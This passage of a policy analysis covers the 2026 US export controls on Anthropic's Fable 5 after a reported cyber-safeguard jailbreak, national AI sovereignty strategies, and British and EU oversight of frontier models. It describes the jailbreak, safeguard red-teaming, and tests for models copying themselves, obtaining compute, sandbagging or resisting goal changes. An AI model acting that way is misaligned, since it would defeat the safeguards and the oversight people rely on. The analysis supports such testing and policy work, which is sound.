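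Rozenshtein considers a different theory, in which the controlled item is the model's answer. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use certain goods, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This argument seems more promising, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers. It would support a ban on every answer to every foreigner only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides dispute. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive on grounds of caution, since officials who suspect a leak stop the export before debating the technical merits.

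Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeds the department's powers. Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that one-off enforcement decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody debated.

The reasons for the order are still largely secret. Lutnick gave none in his letter and did not identify the military-intelligence use he feared. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that no other department had needed to approve the decision. The government does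 not appear to have published the evaluation. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though CAISI may have reached that view only after the order.

### The dispute over the trigger

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate a flaw. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered and how Anthropic responded.

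White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In his account, also reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. Officials told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If that were true, any subscriber could have used abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

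Anthropic says it received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything. It calls the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than the whole range of attacks. When the company later ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including a small Anthropic model and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

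The public evidence on severity favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from the company or from an expert it showed the report to. The argument about attitude is harder to judge. Anthropic trained a new filter in under three weeks and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which lends some support to officials who thought the company could have acted sooner. But the filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often, so the company had a reason other than stubbornness to hesitate.

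Two other explanations have circulated. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would fit the military-intelligence provision better than a jailbreak does, but the claim rests on a single anonymous source, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it. Other observers suspect the order was punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial somewhat by publicly celebrating the order.

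### Biology and loss of control

Officials worried about what people could get Fable 5 to do with software. None of the accounts above involves a biological or chemical weapon, and nobody alleged that either model had escaped its operators' control.

The accounts given by officials, Anthropic and reporters contain no evidence that a biological concern prompted the order, though an undisclosed one remains possible because Lutnick has not explained his reasons. Fable 5 did have a biology filter, but the reported jailbreak concerned its cybersecurity filter. Some of the coverage could suggest a link to weapons of mass destruction. *Horší než zbraň hromadného ničení. Některé modely Anthropicu jsou omezeny*, an article on the Czech site mobilenet.cz, has a headline that begins "Worse than a weapon of mass destruction" but describes only the cyber problem. Just Security's lawyers, writing before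 the letter became public, explained the "is informed" power as a tool against such weapons, which is one of its uses, but Lutnick invoked a different one.

The department could presumably use the same kind of letter if a model gave serious help with a pathogen. Such a letter would be a poor tool against loss of control, because barring foreign staff may remove people who know how to correct the system.

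### Reactions abroad and in Congress

Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He called the problem shared and took it as further evidence that Europe needs more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects. The controls were still in force when G7 leaders met in France that week. Lutnick was in Trump's delegation, and Amodei was due at a working dinner.

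Britain's close relationship with the United States did not exempt it from the order. British users lost Fable 5 along with other foreign users, even though the country's own institute had helped to test the model. Key, in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, compares this with the Trident nuclear programme, for which Britain already depends on American support, and warns that allies could now be locked out of a technology entirely. She adds that the practical damage was small because Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do more damage.

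CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

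### Build models or secure access

European researchers agreed that the shutdown was a warning but drew different lessons from it. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own, because American ones can disappear at any time, for opaque reasons. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks one European supplier would not be enough. He also warns against counting on companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

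Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not believe that Europe can compete with models like Mythos. He would have Europe secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats in trade policy. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind in the past two years, and that Europe lacks both large data centres and the electricity to run them.

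The June order raises problems for both camps. A contract with Anthropic would have protected nobody, because the company had to obey the US government whatever it had promised its customers. Röttger's proposal therefore depends on its other half, the threat of retaliation, or on a commitment from the US government. Building its own models would free Europe from the American veto, but according to Geiping Europe could not do this soon, and its companies would still be using American systems in the meantime. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines digital sovereignty more modestly, as the ability to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, which does not require making all of it.

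### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI said it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no order required it. Mayer Brown describes how an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, showed the models' capabilities to officials, told the government which trusted partners would get them first, and then released them to that small group. The developer called this a short-term step and expected wider availability within weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI also said such reviews were not sustainable.

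The two cases have little in common legally. OpenAI received a request, no rule about nationality applied, and the arrangement resembled the voluntary scheme that Trump had set up on 2 June, which agencies were still working out. In both cases, however, customers outside the chosen group had to wait. OpenAI made its decision two weeks after a competitor lost its two best models in an afternoon. Kessler acknowledged the effect on companies when he told the House committee that they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay out of the voluntary process.

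An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Officials had not explained publicly how they measured that level, so a foreign government choosing a supplier could not tell which future models would need U.S. approval.

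## The case for owning models and computing power

Before June 2026, Canadians who worried about digital sovereignty mostly feared that foreign courts and companies would gain access to Canadian data. Geist (2026), a law professor, argues in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* that they had overlooked the danger of losing access to the best models. Canada's cyber defence agency had obtained Anthropic's most advanced model before the June order, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had called this access essential to protecting Canadian institutions, but Geist points out that nothing guarantees it. Advocates of national ownership conclude that no foreign government should be able to switch off a tool that is essential to a country's security.

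### Why defenders want models nobody can withdraw

If access to an AI model is cut off, a law-abiding hospital or grid operator loses its tool immediately, while criminals can use stolen accounts or a model from another country, and a hostile state may have built its own. This matters because AI now speeds up the search for software flaws. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) mentions a worldwide scramble in October to fix two serious flaws that AI had helped to find in commonly used technology. Anyone defending a network at that time without a capable model would have been at a disadvantage.

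In biology, continuity probably matters more than speed. A laboratory that uses a model to design vaccine candidates builds months of work around it and cannot easily switch to another during an outbreak. A supplier's safeguards may also divert sensitive biology questions, as Fable 5's did. This is sensible for the general public, but a biodefence laboratory has to ask those questions. A state with its own model can decide which of its scientists may ask them.

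Governments are also most likely to restrict a model in a crisis, when they want its capacity for themselves or fear what an enemy might do with it. Their allies need it most at the same time. Even without cutting off access, a government can use its power to do so as leverage, for instance in a trade dispute. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that AI "could be weaponised against us" if the country keeps depending on technology it does not own, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*.

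This reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. An owner can stop and examine a model without anyone's permission, but only if it employs people who know how.

### The European Union, France and Germany

The European Commission proposed its technological-sovereignty package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order, so the order can't have caused it. According to Commission figures cited by Jahangir (2026) in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*, American companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, and the EU spends €264 billion a year, mostly on proprietary American IT.

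The main proposal is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services for public authorities into four tiers. All public bodies would have to use at least the lowest tier, while defence, policing and border management would need higher tiers and independent audits. According to Computer Weekly's *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle*, the requirements range from processing data locally to strict rules on ownership and protection against interference by non-EU countries. A second law, on chips, would let the EU override commercial contracts during a supply crisis.

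The Commission also wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports a plan to invest €10 billion in seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) gives €20 billion for the same call, but that figure includes private as well as public money. The two laws were still under negotiation in November. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a push in the European Parliament to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

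Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended the package as a way to keep hospitals, energy grids and public services running. The package addresses dependence, while the EU deals with chemical and biological misuse and loss of control in a separate law, the AI Act, which applies to both European and foreign developers.

France has gone furthest in replacing foreign suppliers. In January 2026 the government said it would drop Zoom and Microsoft Teams across the civil service by 2027, and it later announced plans to move its workstations from Windows to Linux, according to Engadget's *The European Union reveals details of its tech sovereignty package*. Those plans cover office software, but the armed forces ministry also has a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral to run the company's models on French infrastructure. But the €109 billion of AI investment that President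 Emmanuel Macron announced in February 2025 was mostly private, and much of it came from the United Arab Emirates and a Canadian fund.

Germany has been more willing to buy American technology. In September 2025 the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced a service for the German public sector that would run in German data centres on Microsoft technology. This would keep the data in Germany, but a US order like the one in June could presumably still stop officials from using the model.

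Neither country has made the two dangers a main reason for choosing suppliers. In January 2025, France set up a national institute for evaluating AI, whose remit covers systemic risks to national security in general terms.

### Canada

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, June 2026) is the clearest statement of the ownership case by a middle power. It says that infrastructure must not depend on platforms that can be "restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government". Its "build-partner-buy" rule is to build key capabilities at home where possible, and otherwise share them with trusted allies or buy them.

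The sums, in Canadian dollars, include more than $2 billion in existing commitments to computing power, another $700 million to help smaller companies use domestic computers, and a $500 million fund that can take stakes in promising AI firms. A public supercomputer should be ready by 2031. Companies in talks with the government have proposed 850 megawatts of capacity under Canadian control by 2030, about 15% of the strategy's 5.5-gigawatt forecast for commercial demand by then. Foreign cloud companies would supply much of the rest, and the government says they are welcome.

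Canada counts on its allies and on Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells models to businesses and governments. In February 2026, Canada and Germany founded the Sovereign Technology Alliance to share models, infrastructure and standards for testing AI. Canada's strategy also backs open-source AI to guard against depending on a few closed suppliers.

The strategy is vague on the two dangers. It gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute $50 million to track emerging risks and evaluate models, and promises to work with frontier companies against "cyber and national security threats". It also praises LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is developing AI to oversee autonomous agents. Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, writing in the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026), finds this inadequate.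 He thinks a complete strategy would have named loss of control and AI-enabled bioweapons, among other dangers, as Canadian security interests and given each a mandate and a budget. He anticipates the objection that Canada will never build such systems itself, and replies that this gives it more reason to influence the rules early.

### Britain

In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) presented the Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April as a way for Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". The fund, which the UK government put at £500 million, buys stakes in British AI companies and helps them get computing power.

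The October 2026 Budget increased the fund by £60 million, though reports give figures from 60 to 140 million, in three currencies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), dated 24 October, lists £60 million for the fund and a separate £60 million for a scheme through which the state buys research and development from British firms. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* also lists the two separately. Reid, writing for Bloomberg, combines them into 120 million, which the Indian newspaper carrying the story prints as euros, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) gives the fund's 60 million in dollars. In the final Budget the purchasing scheme had grown to £80 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry's trade body, techUK. This brings the combined total to £140 million, the figure in Professional Security's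 *Budget comments* (2026).

Much more of the Budget's AI money went to security, and here Britain does name the dangers. It set aside £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million goes to a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million to monitoring pathogens and developing countermeasures. The AI Security Institute gets another £120 million. Few governments budget for anything as close to loss of control as the National Agentic Security Unit, which Professional Security reports will get £40 million to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents".

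When announcing the package, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". Yet the biosecurity laboratory will rely heavily on such technology. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* says that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in computing, model credits and support, including trusted access to their models. Google DeepMind hopes to offer access too. This gives British scientists much better tools than £100 million could have bought, but Washington could interrupt the American companies' part with another letter.

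### India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest share pays for computing power, which start-ups and researchers rent at subsidised prices. The mission also supports Indian developers of language models. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a type of risk to manage. They recommend human oversight and a national database of incidents, and rely mainly on voluntary measures. Their examples of malicious use are closer to deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure than to biological weapons.

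Japan's draft budget for fiscal 2026 set aside about 387 billion yen for domestic foundation models, data infrastructure and AI for robots. The country's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 mentions criminal misuse, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, but does not name chemical or biological risks or loss of control, and it contains no penalties for developers. The Japanese AI Safety Institute is responsible for testing and publishes voluntary guidance for companies.

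In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, including ones led by LG and SK Telecom, to compete to build a national foundation model with chips and data from the state. The ministry eliminates teams at successive evaluations. The government planned to spend about 10 trillion won (around $7 billion) on AI in 2026.

It also has binding safety duties. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes them on developers of systems whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (calculations) in total, a threshold set by decree. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry. The duties are general enough to cover biological misuse and loss of control, though the act singles out neither.

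The Korean threshold is high enough that a country could build a respectable national model without triggering the duties. Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters active at each step and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about one-eleventh of the threshold.

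The United Arab Emirates is investing heavily in computing power. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to reach five gigawatts, with OpenAI among its first users. The American chips need US export licences, so the Emirates will own the campus but depend on Washington to equip it. The country also has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. Its national AI strategy predates today's frontier models and mostly concerns the economy and public services. The Emirati company G42 has been more specific than the state about biological weapons, with a safety framework that covers biological threats and offensive cyber capability.

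### Pax Silica

Almost all these programmes need chips that American companies design and a few Asian factories make. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is an attempt to manage that dependence among friendly countries. It covers the supply chain from minerals to data centres, and Jahangir describes it as a US-led effort to coordinate semiconductor export controls aimed at China. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign, and the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. On 1 June, the EU signalled that it would align with the initiative, two days before the Commission presented its plan for technological independence.

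The two policies conflict less than they seem to. Membership may secure a country's chip supply, and some members have bargaining power because AI processors need Korean memory and Japanese materials. But members also accept more American influence over whom they trade with. Owning a data centre protects a state against a sudden order to stop using a model, because the installed chips keep working. A refusal to sell it new chips would take several years to cause harm.

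### Build, buy or run open weights: a worked example

Suppose a country of 40 million people has no frontier AI developer. Its cyber agency needs AI to find flaws in the power grid's software, and its public health laboratory needs it to help analyse pathogens and design vaccines. Then the government of another country bars foreigners from that country's newest models for 18 days, as happened in June.

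| | Build a national model | Buy assured access | Run an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hundreds of millions of dollars for one leading system, then billions to keep up | Usage fees, plus whatever the supplier's government wants in return | Servers and a specialist team, probably millions for two agencies |
| Capability gap | Large for years, unless partners share the work | None while access lasts | Some, changing with each release |
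| During the 18 days | Work continues | Both agencies fall back on older models, if these stay available | Work continues |
| Safeguards the state must supply | All of them, from training onwards | Its own tests, limits on what the system may do, a fallback | Filters, user checks, monitoring and security for its copy |

Cost appears to be the main drawback of building. A middle power could afford to build a single leading system, but the model would soon be outdated. CNA notes that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, about fifteen times Britain's October package. Geist accepts that Canada will not outspend or outbuild the American companies. An alliance like the one between Canada and Germany could share the cost, though each member would then depend on the others to stay.

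Buying gives the cyber agency the best tool in normal times. Geist wants Canada to secure access in the renegotiation of its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. Under this proposal, American officials would hold Canadian firms to the same security requirements as American ones and would not exclude them by nationality. Failing that, Canada would get priority access. But trade agreements usually let a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, and Washington justified the June order on those grounds. Even if the buyer had a valid complaint, no trade panel would rule within 18 days.

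A narrower promise might be more reliable. The US government let a list of approved organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, so it can make exceptions when it wants to. Our imaginary country could ask for its cyber agency and health laboratory to be put on such a list before the next order. This would still be a favour from the supplier's government, but officials could honour it when the order comes.

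The open-weight model keeps running through the cut-off but may be weaker, and Geist says many organisations cannot rely solely on open models. He also rules out Chinese AI, which excludes some of the strongest open-weight models. How much the gap matters depends on the task. Anthropic says that even Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could reproduce the demonstration that started the June dispute. The gap might be much bigger in a long attempt to find new flaws in a power grid.

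The state would also take over most of the supplier's safety work. The health laboratory could remove refusals that get in the way of vaccine research, but a disloyal employee with a copy of the model could remove them too. The state would have to decide who may ask what, keep records of use, protect the model files and check each new version for unwanted behaviour. If the cyber agency let the model act on live systems, the agency would need its own way to stop it.

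This country would probably do best to buy the strongest model and keep an open-weight one running on its own computers, with staff who practise switching between them. Its agencies would then work more slowly during the 18 days instead of stopping. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, recommends a similar approach called "trusted hybrid sovereignty", in which the state uses allied suppliers but insists on legal control and audit rights. On these assumptions, the case for owning computing power is much stronger than the case for training a frontier model, because the fallback needs computers but not a leading domestic AI company.

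### Ownership and control

Matthew da Mota of the Canadian Shield Institute objects that Canada's strategy "mistakes ownership for control". He argues in a Network for Strategic Analysis forum that the sovereignty that matters is the ability to set the terms on which AI enters public institutions and to preserve people's capacity to judge its output. A ministry could own every server and still accept wrong answers because nobody on its staff knows enough to question them.

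Zhang (2026), in *From Sovereignty to Control*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that control of cloud services depends on who can access a system and under what conditions, which a server's location does not settle. BetaKit's *What Canada's AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* complains that federal support for a Microsoft data-centre expansion was treated as sovereignty because the buildings and jobs were in Canada.

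Da Mota is right that buying hardware doesn't create judgement. This is especially true for loss of control, where a state has to notice that a system is misbehaving before it can correct it. But even the best procurement rules would not have kept Fable 5 running on 13 June. To guard against that kind of interruption, a state needs a copy of some model and a computer to run it on.

Partial ownership can be useful even if complete ownership is impossible. In Research Money's *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*, the analyst Mullin says that the aim is to avoid coercion, and that almost anything helps if it reduces a vulnerability in one layer of the technology and gives Canada more options. This seems right as long as the government knows which vulnerability it is paying to reduce. For example, a domestic data centre that runs only an American company's closed model does little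 to protect Canada if access to that model is cut off.

### More developers and more sources of risk

Each new frontier developer adds another place where training can go wrong and another set of weights for someone to steal. It may also face pressure to release models early. State backing can make this worse. Canada plans to take stakes in AI firms and be their main early customer, so the government that ought to stop an unsafe release could lose money by doing so.

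Defenders of national models can answer that most of these projects are well behind the frontier. If attackers can already get similar capability elsewhere, one more model gives them little extra help, and a system too weak to evade its operators' control does not become dangerous because a different country built it. Several national champions, including Cohere, Mistral, Naver and G42, also signed voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks.

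This answer gets weaker as the projects succeed, because a national model good enough to replace Mythos in a cyber agency would be as dangerous as Mythos, and its developer would probably have less experience of containing those dangers. Releasing the model with open weights, as the Emirates do with Falcon, would make any mistake permanent. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring companies that accept public chips or capital to accept outside testing and incident reporting. Applying these conditions only above a compute threshold would not be enough, because a specialised biological model can be useful to a weapon-maker while using far less computation than a chatbot.

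## The case for overseeing models made abroad: Britain and the European Union

Most governments will keep using models trained by foreign companies, however much they spend on their own. British and EU officials have built much of their policy on the view that a state can still protect itself if it can test these models or legally bind the companies that make them. A state does not need to own a model to benefit from testing it. A tester who gets past a chatbot's biology safeguards can show the developer how, so that the developer can fix the weakness before someone malicious finds it. A ministry can also learn how a model behaves before connecting it to important systems.

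Britain employs a strong team of testers but relies on companies to cooperate, because no law obliges them to give the testers access. In the EU, anyone who offers a very capable general-purpose model takes on legal duties that the European Commission can enforce with fines. Unlike most national programmes for owning AI, Britain and the EU both list chemical and biological misuse and loss of control among the risks they examine.

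### What the AI Security Institute tests

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is a research organisation inside the science department. It advises ministers and companies but is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release and with recruiting skilled engineers into government for less than companies pay.

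In chemistry and biology, the institute's staff ask a model questions that would challenge a specialist and have it plan or correct laboratory procedures. They also run trials to measure how much models help novices. Other staff attack the safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they had tried. Getting past the biological safeguards took experts about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Those models are now old, but the comparison gave the developers something they could act on, and a government that read only the companies' own reports might never have seen it.

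To assess the risk of loss of control, the testers check whether a model can do the separate tasks it would need to master, such as obtaining computing power or copying itself to another machine. Passing several of these tasks does not mean that a model has escaped human control, and it is weak evidence of whether the model would try. The testers also look for models that deliberately do badly on a test.

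The AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the Prime Minister on the growing risks at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also said they remained highly uncertain.

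### Access by consent

Companies give the institute access voluntarily. Since no statute sets the terms, a developer decides which model the testers see, how long they have before launch and whether they may examine a version without safeguards. Developers have had good reasons to agree, because the institute finds flaws they would rather fix before a launch than after, and few other bodies have had comparable staff.

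*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the limits of this arrangement. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or that a company will disclose an incident. If the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, the institute can warn ministers but cannot delay the launch.

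Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that other public bodies and American non-profits increasingly compete for the same work. A developer that can get a good safety test at home has less need for a British one.

The institute can download and test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, including a Chinese model whose developer would not have cooperated. But by then everyone else can download it too. Although the testers can tell hospitals and ministries what to watch for, they are too late to stop a novice from using the model for something dangerous.

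### The October package and the AI Biosecurity Lab

Most of the money Britain announced on 24 October 2026 goes to this kind of expertise. CNA puts the package at about £600 million. HM Treasury says the institute's extra £120 million is for testing, research and technical standards. The £165 million for biosecurity pays for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab.

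The Cabinet Office says the lab will initially work to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will not test whether chatbots help people make weapons, at least at first. The initial work would help after a natural outbreak as well as an attack, whether or not the attacker had used AI, so it protects Britain without relying on control of anyone's model. The lab is part of a 2023 strategy to make the country resilient to a range of biological risks by 2030, with a new network of national biosecurity centres, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*.

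The help from OpenAI and Anthropic, worth up to £200 million, is all in kind. The Cabinet Office says that each company will provide half, and that OpenAI will give trusted access to "its most capable relevant models" under its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Google DeepMind's scientists will also do research with the lab, and Basecamp Research, a London company, will contribute its own biological models.

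Some of these promises are firmer than others. "Up to" sets no minimum, and someone will have to decide which models are relevant. Credits are also worth less to the lab than cash, because the lab can spend them only on the donor's services.

### Parliament asks for a law

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or any duty to report incidents. It also cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

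The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The institute would supply the evidence, ministers would decide which risks the country accepts, and the regulator would enforce their decisions. Developers had told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

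Ministers have not taken up the proposal so far. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always remain in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's account, says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The only bill it promises is on cybersecurity. The bill would cover essential services, data centres and IT providers and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not give the institute a right to see a new model.

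A law would have its own limits. The committee accepts that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain and regulate work that companies do there, such as Google DeepMind's in London, but it could not make an American company pause a training run in Texas. The threat of losing British customers might persuade the company to cooperate, but the EU can make the same threat with a much larger market.

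### How a model comes under the EU's strictest rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because capability is difficult to measure in a way that would satisfy a court, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations in total.

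The European threshold is a tenth of South Korea's. A model with 100 billion active parameters would cross it if trained on about 17 trillion tokens, so a fairly capable national model could fall under the European rules while staying far below the Korean threshold.

A provider, the company that develops a model and offers it under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or it learns that the model will. Companies book computing power long in advance, so the Commission may receive notice before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's performance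 on benchmarks and its number of users.

The power to designate smaller models matters because training computation is an imperfect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. But the power may not cover specialised biological design tools, since they may not count as general-purpose models.

### The provider's duties and the Code of Practice

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and tampering. These duties apply wherever the provider is based, and a company outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Releasing the weights openly does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

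The Act's preamble covers both dangers, though its articles name neither. The preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting the Act's general duties. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral were among the first to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

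Under that chapter, signatories must examine four risks for every model in the group: CBRN, loss of control, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category includes accidents as well as attacks. It covers cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do, so it includes help to skilled teams as well as novices. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible sources such as deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

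Before testing a model, the provider defines tiers for each risk, mostly by what a model can do, and says which tier it would find unacceptable. Suppose a company has decided that a model must not give a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen, and tests show that a new model is close to that limit. The company has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the margin is too small, it has to add safeguards and test again before going ahead. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. The provider sends the results to the AI Office in a report on the model.

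The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident. A model copying its own parameters to an outside computer would count as a serious security breach, and the provider would have five days to make that report. In Britain, which has no equivalent duty, the provider could choose not to report it.

The company still assesses its own model first, since it defines the risk tiers and runs most of the tests. This is a weakness, but it differs from self-policing because the Commission can ask for the evidence and reject the company's conclusion.

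### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the provider to reduce that risk, and ultimately to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that breaks the rules, or refuses access for an evaluation, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

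This is much more than the AI Security Institute can do. But the Act does not require a provider to get a licence or the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so much depends on whether the AI Office notices a problem quickly.

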